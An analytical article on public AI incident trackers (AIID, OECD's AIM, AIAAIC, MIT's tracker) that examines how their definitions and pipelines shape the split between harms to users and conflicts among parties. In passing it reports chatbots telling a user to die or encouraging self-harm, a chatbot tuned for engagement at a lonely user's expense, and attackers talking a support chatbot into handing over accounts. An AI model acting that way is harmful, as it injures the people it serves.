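# AI incident counts: how failures divide between harm to users and conflicts among parties, and how reporting skews the division

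## What AI incident trackers record, and the two kinds of failure

An AI incident tracker is a public collection of reports about events in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused harm or nearly did. Developers and policy researchers use trackers to learn how systems fail after release. The three main trackers overlap but differ in method and size. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined all three in September 2026, merged the duplicates and counted 9,001 incidents since the start of 2016.

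The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation. Editors write its entries from public reports, most of them news articles. Its founders took aviation as their model. The database's paper *Defining an “AI Incident”* argues that flying owes much of its safety to a shared archive of past accidents and incidents. In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident substantially raises the risk of an accident. A cockpit fire that the crew puts out quickly is an incident, but it is an accident if it burns them.

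An expert group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, develops the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AIM is meant to track incidents in real time and provide evidence for policy discussions. It uses language models to sort news articles from around the world.

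The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC) began in June 2019 as a private project to understand the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* entry, and later became an independent public-interest resource. Its scope includes algorithms and automation that many people would not call AI. AIAAIC's submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, particularly invites reports of events with demonstrable harm and events in which a system's opacity, real or perceived, fed a controversy or backlash. A public dispute can therefore interest the editors before anyone has demonstrated harm, while a failure that one person suffers in private can fit only the first category.

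### What counts as an incident

The three trackers define "incident" differently. The table below condenses the definitions that Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) collected in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

| Tracker | What qualifies as an incident | Harm that nearly happened | Slow harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, with an AI system implicated | Incident | Incident only if editors can tie it to a specific event or traceable episode |
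| AIM | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, to which an AI system led directly or indirectly | Hazard | Incident, since the definition extends to a "circumstance or series of events" |
| AIAAIC | A sudden event that comes to public notice, amounts to a crisis, emergency, loss or disruption, and does harm or might do so | Incident | Outside the definition |

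*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that misses a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car hits a pedestrian, all three trackers count an incident. If the pedestrian jumps clear, the AIID still counts an incident, because something outside the system prevented the injury. The OECD's definitions make the same event a hazard, meaning an event in which AI could plausibly have led to harm. AIAAIC's wording makes it an incident if it becomes public. If the junction is empty, the AIID's editors would probably file the report as an "issue", their category for a risk that has not yet produced an event, while the OECD would again count a hazard. Anyone comparing totals therefore has to know whether the AIM figure includes hazards. The word "incident" can also confuse readers, since the OECD reserves it for actual harm and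 aviation reserves it for close calls.

Formally, the AIID also accepts alleged harm, while the OECD requires realised harm. The difference is smaller in practice because neither tracker establishes whether the claims are true. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) states that the database does not independently adjudicate the claims it records, and the OECD does not verify the news reports behind AIM. Both trackers therefore contain public claims, sorted under different headings.

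The word "sudden" in AIAAIC's definition matters more for the question of who suffers. A chatbot user who withdraws from friends over a year has suffered no sudden event, and neither has a trade that gradually loses customers to a ranking algorithm. AIAAIC also collects "controversies", so it may include some slow harms. The AIID has a milder version of this limit. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) called their own definition "eventy" and described a backlog of submissions that did not meet it. Under the current guide, ongoing harm counts as an incident if a source describes a bounded deployment with traceable decisions, while statistical disparities without identifiable events are classed as issues.

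The AIID's second limit is that a failure must have consequences to count. Atherton and McGregor exclude a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on, and an outage that did no documented damage, even if thousands of users complained. The threshold is reasonable, because without one every software defect would become an incident. But it removes most of the everyday disappointments of people who use AI systems before counting starts. It also removes diffuse social complaints, such as general worry about AI propaganda, and misleading political images that lack a bounded deployment and a documented consequence. The definitions alone don't show whether the threshold excludes more everyday failures or more social complaints.

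### Failing the user, and serving one party against another

An AI system's principal is a person or organisation whose instructions or interests it ought to serve. The term comes from law and economics. In a user-level failure, the system fails the person using it, and the harm falls mainly on that person. In a conflict among parties, the system serves one party at another's expense, or the parties disagree about whose wishes it should follow.

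Allmendinger and colleagues open their paper with two incidents from November 2024 that illustrate the contrast, both involving Alphabet, Google's parent company. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The harm fell on the user, and no other party stood to gain from the message. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, threatening their revenue and press freedom. This harm fell on the outlets, while the people searching may have noticed nothing wrong. The outlets depend on a ranking that also has to serve searchers, other publishers and Alphabet, and one site can rise in it only if another falls.

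The paper's terms do not distinguish these two cases. The "AI actor" is the organisation that provides or deploys a system and the "AI subject" is whoever the system affects, so Alphabet is the actor in both cases, and the student and the news outlets are subjects. Only the account of each incident shows whether the subject was also the user.

In a deepfake scam, the user is the wrongdoer. They clone a voice, call the victim and ask for money. The cloning tool does what its user wants, and the victim is harmed. Atherton and McGregor class such a case as misuse even if the tool functioned as designed, and Hoffmann and Frase likewise note that the AI itself has not failed in cases of deepfake pornography. By the definitions above, a deepfake scam is a severe conflict.

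Other incidents fit both kinds. A driver-assistance system that steers into oncoming traffic may injure both its own driver and the people in the other car. Or a company may tune a chatbot to keep people talking, because longer sessions bring in more revenue, and leave a lonely user worse off. This looks like a user-level failure because the user is harmed, but the cause is a conflict, since the system served the company at the user's expense. Coders will classify the incident differently depending on whether they look only at the victim or at the motive.

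Some accidents fit neither definition well. In 2018 a self-driving Uber in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian after its model, according to Hoffmann and Frase, had trouble classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians. The car malfunctioned, but the victim was a bystander, not a user. Nobody gained from the death or disagreed about what the car should have done.

People cite incident counts in a dispute over research priorities. Much of the work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, aims to build an assistant that serves one person well. Defenders of that aim hold that the most common failures are systems letting down the person relying on them, and that trackers miss most of these. Critics reply that the recorded harms fall largely on people other than the user, so a perfectly loyal assistant would not prevent them and would make deepfake scammers more effective.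 Testing either claim against the trackers requires knowing which kind of failure each incident was.

### Inferring the kind of failure from existing labels

None of the main classification schemes records this directly. Sidhu and colleagues list three families of taxonomies that the AIID hosts, none of which has been applied to the whole database. The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy describes a system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical fault that caused the incident, but not the victim.

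The harm taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) comes closer. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, annotators note whether a specific entity suffered the harm, whether a minor was involved and whether anyone received different treatment because of a protected characteristic. None of the fields defined there records whether the injured party was the system's user. The closest one records whether somebody built or deployed the system in order to do the harm. It would cover many scams but not the case of the Turkish news outlets, unless Google had meant to hurt them.

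The third family comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository. One of its taxonomies sorts by cause (entity, intention and timing) and another by risk domain. The repository's incident tracker, which uses AIID data, has filters for risk domain, entity, timing, severity and the AI system's purpose, but none that separates users from other parties.

The trackers' own descriptive fields are more promising. The AIID names harmed or nearly harmed parties, and AIM lists affected stakeholders. A tag such as "chatbot users" is a fair sign of a user-level failure. Matching victims against users across a whole dataset is harder because the records are inconsistent about who counts as a user. The AIID's deployer field may contain an employer, a platform, an ordinary user or an attacker. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the EU AI Act, under which a person who uses a system privately is not a deployer. They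 mention an incident at Meta for which the AIID lists the hackers as deployers alongside the company.

A cruder method assigns each of MIT's seven risk domains, which several studies have used to sort incidents, to the kind of failure it mainly contains. Domain 3, misinformation, has to be split because its two subdomains belong to different kinds. The resulting mapping is a convention that no tracker has adopted.

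| Reading | MIT domains | A case that strains it |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly user-level | 3.1 false information; 5 human-computer interaction; 7 AI system safety, failures and limitations | A self-driving car with faulty perception kills a pedestrian (7) |
| Mainly conflict | 3.2 harm to the information ecosystem; 4 malicious actors and misuse; 6 socioeconomic and environmental harm | An attacker talks a support chatbot into handing over a customer's account, so the system also fails the customer it serves (4) |
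| Mixed | 1 discrimination and toxicity; 2 privacy and security | A chatbot's abuse hurts its user, while a biased hiring tool hurts applicants who never chose it (both 1) |

Allmendinger and colleagues drew a similar line for a different purpose. They group subdomains 2.2 (security vulnerabilities), 3.1 and 7.3 as "system failures", and 3.2, 4.1 and 6.1 as "social system harms". Their grouping matches the crosswalk, including the split of misinformation between 3.1 and 3.2, except that the crosswalk treats 2.2 as mixed. This agreement is only limited support, because their categories depend on whether a system broke or society suffered, and they describe system failures as directly harming the company, which is different from harming the user.

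The crosswalk errs in at least two directions. It can overstate user-level failure, because a domain describes a type of harm and not the victim's relation to the system. A lawyer who files a brief with fabricated citations has received false information (3.1), but the court and the opposing party are also harmed. The Uber crash would count as user-level for the same reason. The crosswalk can also understate user-level failure. The message to the student, one of the clearest user-level cases, might be classed as toxic content and so fall into the mixed group. The Turkish case is less likely to be misclassified, because harm to the information ecosystem and socioeconomic harm both count as conflicts among parties.

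The labels are fairly consistent. When Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models code the same incidents, the models agreed on risk type with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.88 to 0.90. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.83 for who suffered the harm and 0.66 to 0.84 for who deployed the system. Risk domains can therefore be counted more reliably than the parties involved, but they are a less direct guide to whether a failure harmed users or was a conflict among parties.

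The mixed group also limits precision. Let *u*, *c* and *m* be the shares of incidents in the user-level, conflict and mixed groups. Even if every other incident is assigned correctly, the true user-level share could be anywhere from *u* to *u* + *m*, and the conflict share from *c* to *c* + *m*. For example, if the shares were 30, 40 and 30 per cent, user-level failures could make up between 30 and 60 per cent of the total, so either kind could be the majority.

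## Counts in the edited databases

The AIID counts incidents, not articles or victims, and an editor decides where each incident begins and ends.

### From a news article to an incident ID

Anyone can submit a source through a form on the database's website. Submitters enter the source's web address, title, author, publication date and full text, and judge whether it describes an incident or only an issue. Atherton and McGregor split the editor's work into two passes. The editor files the source as a report, then opens or updates an incident ID, a numbered record that summarizes the event in the database's own words. One ID can hold many reports, and only IDs count toward the total.

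Before opening a new ID, the editor checks the source against the database's definition of an incident. The editor counts an AI system as implicated if the same harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. The editor also searches existing records for the people, places and systems involved. If the event is already recorded, the editor adds the new source to the existing ID, so a later lawsuit or a second newspaper's article adds a report but not an incident. This limits one way public controversies could dominate the count, since a scandal covered in two hundred articles counts once, the same as a failure covered in one.

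The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and names the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. The editor dates the incident by the event where a source gives that date, and uses the publication date only as a last resort. Taxonomy labels are optional. Atherton and McGregor warn that counts by tag, including the tags for harmed parties, reflect current tagging practice and may change when editors clean up older records. They expanded the vocabulary for classes of user only in the October 2026 edition of their guide, so a count of tags such as "chatbot users" would probably miss some older cases.

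The implication test leaves room for judgement, and stricter editors would remove more scams than malfunctions. Fake celebrity endorsements and calls from a supposed relative in trouble are older than generative AI, so a strict editor could argue that many victims of deepfake scams would have lost their money anyway. The AIID admits many such cases, often with the word "purportedly" in the title. A legal brief full of invented citations passes the test more easily, because the errors come straight from the system. Editors also leave out some conflicts. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, a quarterly review of new records, notes that the AIID generally excludes political satire made with AI. It does record cases in which an institution blurs the line between real and altered evidence, such as an arrest photo that the White House allegedly altered before sharing it in January 2026.

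One ID may also cover one victim or thousands. An automated moderation system's wrongful bans of more than 8,000 Discord users count as a single incident, as does a Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims. But AI-generated airport videos that showed Kosovo's diaspora supporting the politician Albin Kurti have one ID, and similar videos that showed them opposing him have another. Editors may also keep a record for a whole campaign alongside records for events within it, if both are useful.

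This matters most for chatbots, which can repeat the same mistake with a great many users. McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed the term "variant" for a distinct incident that involves the same system as an earlier one and has substantially similar causes and harms. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used a language model to search the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching incidents for 2025. The model estimated that those 12 records represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, because two of them summarised behaviour across whole platforms. A scam is easier to file as a separate event because it usually has a particular target and loss. Counting records may therefore understate harm to users more than it understates conflicts among parties.

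### Who submits reports

Mengesha and colleagues report that the AIID had received 5,866 submissions by the time of their study in spring 2026. Only 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of them (84 per cent), an average of 40 each. An unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the other 934. The submissions included news articles, academic articles, legal filings and social media posts.

The contributors' correspondence with the database indicates that most of them work passively, sending in articles about incidents when they come across them. Some also set up keyword alerts, or use language models and machine translation to find reports in other languages. The count therefore depends on what journalists publish and what a small group of volunteers happens to read or search for. CSET, the Georgetown centre behind one of the AIID's taxonomies, uses the term "citizen reporting" for systems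 like this, in which the public, journalists and watchdog organisations supply the reports.

The companies that run AI systems see many more failures, but they have not become regular contributors to the AIID. McGregor (2026), who founded the database, attributes this in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* to legal risk, since a written record of harm can become evidence against the company that wrote it. Bad advice from a chatbot therefore reaches the AIID mainly when the person who received it tells a reporter, sues or posts in public. Deepfake victims face the same barrier, but police forces, banks and fact-checkers often publicise scams on their behalf, while few institutions do the same for people who received bad advice.

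### Totals and the pace of additions

Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) when the OECD's automated monitor held 9,218. In mid-November 2026, the newest record on the AIID's front page was Incident 1828. The database holds slightly fewer incidents than that number suggests, because editors retire an ID when they merge two records of the same event.

| Period of addition | Incident IDs | Number of IDs |
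|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | 210 |

Editors created 466 IDs in the twelve months to July 2026, more than a quarter of all the IDs issued up to then. The pace rose from 36 a month between February and April 2026 to about 60 a month after July. These rates reflect when editors recorded incidents, some of which happened years earlier. The May to July batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and an investment scam dated 2020. The counts for past years therefore keep growing when incidents are grouped by the year they happened.

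### How editorial projects create clusters

Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 explains where some of the growth came from. Reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election led him to read the local coverage and then collect earlier cases that had received little attention abroad. Judging by their titles, 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo. Those 15 include 14 of the 25 incidents in the group for political influence operations, so without this project that group would have been less than half its size.

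Atherton's roundup for the previous quarter, February to April 2026, describes similar concentrated searches of news outlets and fact-checking services in the Balkans and south-eastern Europe. Nine of the 22 scams in that batch came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and most of the nine were fake endorsements of medical products by well-known doctors or celebrities. At least seven of the nine date from 2023 or 2024.

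These searches complicate the claim that trackers over-record public controversies. The Balkan scams and the Kosovo videos were conflicts among parties, and most had been missing from the AIID for months or years. They were public in their own countries, but contributors who mainly read English had missed them. But fact-checkers examine videos and claims that circulate in public, so searching their archives turns up political fakes and fraudulent advertisements much more readily than bad advice that a chatbot gave to one person. The new records filled a geographic gap but may have widened the difference between the counts of conflicts and private failures.

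Other projects added incidents to the opposite side. The same quarter's batch includes robotaxi incidents dated from February 2025 to April 2026, which account for eight of the eleven IDs from 1537 to 1547. The group for robots and vehicles grew from 7 incidents in one quarter to 18 in the next, but the record contains no evidence that robots became more than twice as dangerous. Atherton also mentions a cluster of older chatbot cases, and he warns against treating any of the groups as a measure of how often a harm occurs.

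The groups do show what the database contains. The table below combines a few of Atherton's headings so that both quarters use the same groups, and interprets each group using the definitions of user-level failure and conflict.

| Group of incidents | February to April 2026 | May to July 2026 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and consumer fraud | 22 | 27 | Conflict |
| Political misinformation and influence operations | 16 | 25 | Conflict |
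| Synthetic sexual images and abuse | 11 | 12 | Conflict |
| Pricing, employment, profiling and gambling | 3 | 5 | Conflict |
| Errors in legal, journalistic and official documents | 10 | 19 | Mainly user-level |
| Chatbots and companions | 9 | 11 | Mainly user-level |
| Vehicles, robots and medical devices | 7 | 18 | Mainly user-level |
| Privacy, identity and likeness | 12 | 12 | Mixed |
| Public authorities and institutional decisions | 7 | 8 | Mixed |
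| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 | Mixed |
| Total | 109 | 148 | |

Over the two quarters, 121 of the 257 incidents were conflicts, 74 were mainly user-level failures and 62 were mixed. Conflicts make up 47 per cent of the total if none of the mixed incidents are counted as conflicts, and 71 per cent if all of them are. User-level failures likewise make up between 29 and 53 per cent, and they are a majority only if at least 55 of the 62 mixed incidents are counted with them.

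The incident titles suggest that even this share is too high. In six of the 11 incidents in the chatbot group for May to July, the victims or intended victims were people other than the user. These include a mass shooting at Florida State University and a school stabbing in Finland, in which the attackers allegedly consulted ChatGPT beforehand. Four of the vehicle and robot incidents injured or struck people who were not using the system, including a cyclist and a boy whom a humanoid robot kicked at a public demonstration. In the other direction, two of the "political" incidents are user-level failures, in which chatbots told users that authentic war images were fake or came from somewhere else. Moving all of these cases would lower the highest possible user-level share to about half.

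The Kosovo project's 15 records raised conflicts' share of the May to July batch from 41 to 47 per cent, before counting any mixed cases. Without those records or the run of eight robotaxi incidents, the share would have been 43 per cent. One editor's research plans can therefore shift a quarter's split by several percentage points, though in this quarter they didn't reverse it.

### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

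The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* is a larger classification that covers the whole AIID. A language model labels each incident by cause and risk domain, and estimates the AI system's risk level under the EU AI Act and the severity of harm in 13 categories. Arcola AI, a company that works with the repository, built and runs the software.

The MIT AI Risk Repository has revised its summary at least once. The table below compares an older version, still online in August 2026, with the one online in November.

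| Finding | Older version (August 2026) | Newer version (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common domain | 4, malicious actors: 35% | 4, malicious actors |
| Second most common domain | 7, AI system safety, failures and limitations: 22% | 7, AI system safety, failures and limitations |
| Domain 4 incidents that were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation (4.3) | 329 of 426 | "The vast majority" |
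| Incidents with an intentional cause | 51% | About half |
| Most common purpose of the system | Generating deepfake video | Generating deepfake video |
| High risk under the EU AI Act | 35% | 26% |
| Unacceptable risk under the EU AI Act | 3% | 5% |

The older figures are dated August but describe an earlier state of the database. If 426 incidents were 35 per cent of the total, the total was about 1,200, which the AIID reached in autumn 2025. Domain 7 held roughly 270 of those incidents. The single subdomain of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation was larger, at about 27 per cent of all incidents.

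The fall in the high-risk share from 35 to 26 per cent suggests that the labels may not be stable. New incidents alone could explain it only if no more than about one in ten of them was high risk, compared with more than one in three before. This is possible, since many recent additions are deepfake scams, but a change in the classifier is at least as likely. According to the repository, the classifier has been developed iteratively and corrected using spot-checks. Differences between versions may therefore reflect changes in the classifier as well as new incidents.

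The domain ranking has been more stable. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's yearly charts, the share of incidents in the fraud subdomain rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share with an intentional cause. The share that came from a system's lack of capability or robustness fell over the same period, though the number of such incidents may not have fallen, because the database grew throughout. Systems for generating video, voice or images now account for about half of all incidents. Late additions also change the shares for past years. The Balkan scams from 2023 and 2024 entered the AIID only in 2026, which raised the fraud share for those earlier years.

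### Applying the crosswalk to the domains

The tracker's written summary gives exact shares only for domains 4 and 7, which leaves 43 per cent of incidents in domains 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. Under the crosswalk, domain 4 counts as conflict and domain 7 as mainly user-level. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports no more than three incidents a year in domain 6, socioeconomic and environmental harm, from 2015 to 2025. That is at most 33 incidents, or about 3 per cent of the older total. The other 40 per cent or more is split in unstated proportions among discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, and human-computer interaction.

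The range for the whole database is therefore wide. Let *r* be the fraction of the remaining 43 per cent that is really user-level. Then the two shares are:

user-level = 22 + 43*r* per cent

conflict = 35 + 43(1 − *r*) per cent

If *r* is 0, user-level failures make up 22 per cent and conflicts 78 per cent; if *r* is 1, the shares are 65 and 35 per cent. User-level failures are the majority only if they account for about two-thirds of the remaining incidents, whereas conflicts need slightly more than a third. The condition for conflicts is easier to meet, because domains 1 and 2 are mixed and domain 3 includes harm to the information ecosystem. It may still not be met, because the remainder also includes domain 5 and false information given to users, both of which count as user-level.

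The result is firmer for 2025. In the older version of the tracker, malicious actors (domain 4) account for 57 per cent of that year's incidents. If these are genuine conflicts, conflicts were the majority even if every incident in the other six domains was user-level. A few may also be user-level failures, similar to the reported takeovers of Instagram accounts through Meta's support chatbot in May 2026. Such cases would have to make up about one in eight of the domain 4 incidents to bring the 2025 conflict share down to half, and most of the domain consists of scams, in which the victim is rarely the person operating the AI.

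In nearly all the conflicts in this majority, the user is the wrongdoer. Conflicts in which an organisation's system weighs the interests of several parties, as when a ranking algorithm cuts traffic to news outlets, would mostly fall in domain 6, which is almost empty. The same contrast appears in the roundups, which over two quarters list 49 scams and 8 incidents involving prices, employment, profiling or gambling. This is partly because the AIID requires a traceable event, and software that nudges up rents across a city rarely produces one. Lawsuits sometimes supply the event, as with the San Diego landlord UDR, which allegedly used RealPage's algorithms to set rents.

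The AIID gives some support to critics who say that harms fall largely on people other than the user, but it is a poor guide to how AI systems handle competing interests. Counting harm to third parties and the handling of competing interests together as "conflict" can make research on fair arbitration between parties look better supported by incident data than it is. Much of the data describes fraud, and the obvious responses to fraud are limits on misuse, identity checks and better policing of advertisements.

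### What agreement with experts does and does not guarantee

According to the repository, its language-model classifier agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. In November 2026, the repository described the supporting article as forthcoming. If the claim holds, replacing the model with another human coder would not make the labels much more reliable. This is useful because few teams could label a dataset of this size by hand every few months.

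Agreement with experts is a relative standard, however. Two experts may often disagree about whether a chatbot's false claim about a politician is misinformation, toxicity or a system failure, and a classifier that matches them would inherit that uncertainty. The summary does not give an agreement score for each domain, so the classifier could be excellent at recognising scams but weak on the borderline cases that decide the size of *r*. Overall agreement also does not rule out a consistent bias. If the model put every story containing the word "deepfake" into subdomain 4.3, it could still agree with experts on most incidents while inflating the conflict share, because most deepfake stories are scams.

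If one in ten of the incidents in domain 4 belonged elsewhere, and no errors ran in the opposite direction, the domain's share would fall from 35 to about 32 per cent. That shift is small compared with the 43 per cent of incidents in domains that don't show who was harmed or whose shares the summary leaves out. More accurate labelling within the same seven domains would therefore narrow the range very little. A separate field recording whether the victim was the system's user would narrow it a great deal, and a language model could probably fill it in from the same reports.

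Agreement also covers only the incidents that reached the database. According to the repository, the AIID relies on voluntary submissions, the quality of the reports varies, and some sampling bias is inevitable. A perfect classifier would correctly label the Kosovo videos as conflicts, but it could not detect that they were in the database because one editor had gone looking for them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that editors often have to write a record while the cause, severity or extent of the harm is still unclear. The language model's input is the same incomplete reports, so agreement about the labels cannot supply the missing facts.

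## Counts in the OECD's automated news monitor

AIM holds more than ten times as many entries as the AIID, mainly because no editor has to write them. Software finds events in the news, and language models select and describe those that qualify.

### From news article to entry

Event Registry, a commercial news-monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". It passes on to AIM only events it has tagged with an AI-related concept, such as machine learning, generative AI, self-driving cars or facial recognition.

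According to the OECD, GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, then reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to AI harm. A larger model, GPT-4o, checks the rest and labels each one an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The models repeat these steps on the full text of every article in the event, and the event takes the label that most of its articles received. For example, an event labeled an incident from its summary becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labeled hazards. If no article qualifies, AIM drops the event.

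Another model, o3-mini, then writes the title and summary and fills in the fields for harm type, affected stakeholders, industry and country. It works from three articles by different outlets, which AIM picks by each outlet's ranking in its own country. The model does this only once, when the entry goes online, so the fields may never include a victim or cause that reporters identify a month later. AIM then compares the new summary with the ten most similar existing ones, and o3-mini decides whether to merge any of them.

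Automated collection removes the AIID's dependence on a small group of volunteers who mainly read English. Entries from a few days in 2026 came from Egypt, Greece, Romania, South Korea and Turkey. But a failure is still counted only if the press reports it in terms that Event Registry recognises as being about AI. A newspaper might report that "a computer error" stopped someone's benefits without mentioning an algorithm. The OECD acknowledges that AIM probably holds only a subset of all incidents, and plans to add an open submission form, court rulings and decisions by regulators.

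### Split events and composite stories

AIM's daily run covers events that are one to four days old, and it collects articles about each event for four days. According to the OECD, the system is likely to treat articles published later as a separate event. The similarity check should catch some of these repeats, but not all. For example, AIM listed Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books as an incident dated 2 December 2026, although the company had agreed to it in 2025. The entry mentions the Croatian author Kristian Novak, so a follow-up story about him probably triggered it.

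In AIM, a dispute that produces a lawsuit, a hearing and a settlement can count several times, whereas an AIID editor would add the follow-up reports to the existing record. Mengesha and colleagues point out that articles about an incident often appear months or years later, as news reports give way to analysis and trend pieces.

They also found many "composite narratives", entries that describe a general pattern or a possible vulnerability instead of one event. Merging can also wrongly combine unrelated stories. An entry from April 2026 covers two from China, one about manipulative AI videos aimed at elderly people and the other about a fake video of a building collapse.

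Copyright disputes stay in the news for years, so repeat entries inflate the number of conflicts. Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide also stay in the news, which inflates the number of user-level failures. When Mengesha and colleagues removed composite stories and duplicates from 77 entries about chatbots and self-harm in 2025, only three individual cases remained. AIM misses most harm to users, but it can repeatedly count the few cases that attract press coverage.

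The classifier has also counted successful uses of AI as incidents. In April 2026, OECD's *AIM* listed a South Korean brokerage's use of AI to block suspicious transactions. The stated reason was that the system had played a pivotal role in preventing harm. *AIM* also listed software that helped London's Metropolitan Police uncover misconduct among its own officers. The explanations attached to December's entries mention a "Beneficial Use" label, so the classifier may now screen out such cases.

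### Totals and rates

Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM in spring 2026, a total of 14,530. The total was about 14,557 in late April and about 19,565 at the start of December. If the ratio of incidents to hazards had stayed the same, the December total would include roughly 12,400 incidents.

The ratio may have shifted towards hazards, though. Of 17 entries dated 1 and 2 December 2026, nine were hazards, and seven of those recorded a warning or a forecast, including Elon Musk's remarks about human extinction and a Danish central bank warning about cyber risk. Such entries document what people fear, which is useful for policy, but they provide little evidence of how AI systems fail. Five of the seven warnings and forecasts concerned cybersecurity or deepfakes, so including hazards would also make conflicts look more common than they are among recorded harms.

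The count rose by about 23 entries a day between late April and early December. The OECD's methodology page gives two other daily rates, "around 10" and an average of 30. The lower rate fits 2025, for which *AIM*'s monthly average is usually quoted as 324, up from 92 in 2022. The trade article *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put the 2025 average at about 330. The current pace of 23 a day is about 690 a month, but this figure includes hazards and perhaps older events added late, so it does not show that incidents doubled in a year.

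Figures for earlier years depend heavily on the collection date. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026) analysed 3,494 AIM records that researchers at Fordham University had downloaded in October 2024. In those records, the average rose from 12.0 incidents a month before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 95.9 a month afterwards. The article describes this as a 4.6-fold increase, but its figures give an eightfold one.

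These numbers are hard to reconcile with an average of 92 a month in 2022. The Fordham dataset has only 1,288 incidents from January 2014 to November 2022. At 92 a month, 2022 alone would account for about 1,000, leaving fewer than 300 for the previous eight years. The two averages more likely come from different versions of AIM. The OECD replaced its older machine-learning classifier with language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling earlier entries with the new method. A chart that joins figures from before and after the change partly shows the change in software.

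### Rising counts and a falling share

The OECD also reports AIM's entries as a percentage of all AI events that Event Registry detects. According to the front page, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The share has fallen because total AI news has grown faster than the number of incidents in it.

The OECD's methodology page describes about 1,000 AI events a day, of which around 10, or 1 per cent, become entries. At 23 entries a day, the monitor would have to detect about 2,300 AI events a day for that share to stay the same, and more for it to fall.

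The count measures how many harmful events the press reported and the pipeline accepted. Mengesha and colleagues argue that it depends on the amount of AI use, how often use leads to harm, and how readily people report the harm. The share corrects for the volume of AI coverage, but not for any of these three separately. When technology companies launch more products or raise more money, journalists write more AI stories and the share falls, even if no system has become safer. The share can also fall if editors lose interest in a familiar kind of failure.

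Neither the count of harms nor their share of incidents measures the risk to a person using an AI system. If the number of users doubles and the count rises by half, the risk per user falls by a quarter, while the share could rise or fall depending on what else is in the news. A falling share is therefore weak evidence that AI is becoming safer, and a rising count is weak evidence that it is becoming more dangerous.

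### The fourteen themes

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) groups AIM's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time. It finds that some themes are gaining share, some are losing it, and others come and go.

These patterns are also based on each theme's share of reports. If a theme grows from 30 reports out of 100 to 60 out of 300, its reports have doubled but its share has fallen from 30 to 20 per cent. A surge of deepfake stories could therefore make a theme such as health decline even if the press reported more medical failures than before. A theme that comes and goes may reflect one scandal or court case rather than a harm that stopped and started again.

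The OECD's summary names five of the themes. The table below interprets them using the definitions of user-level failure and conflict.

| Theme | Reading | Cases that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media | Mainly conflict | The user makes the fake, and the person it depicts or deceives is harmed |
| Cyberattacks | Mainly conflict | An attacker uses AI against a target, though an attack on an assistant may also harm its own user |
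| Child safety | Mixed | A companion chatbot harms a child who talks to it, while an image generator harms children who never used it |
| Privacy | Mixed | A chatbot exposes its user's data, while facial recognition identifies strangers |
| Health | Mixed | Bad medical advice harms the person who asked for it, while an insurer's algorithm denies a patient's claim |

None of the five themes covers only harm to users. Child safety, for example, can include both a chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm and a classmate who makes fake nude images, so more coverage of it could support either side of the dispute over research priorities.

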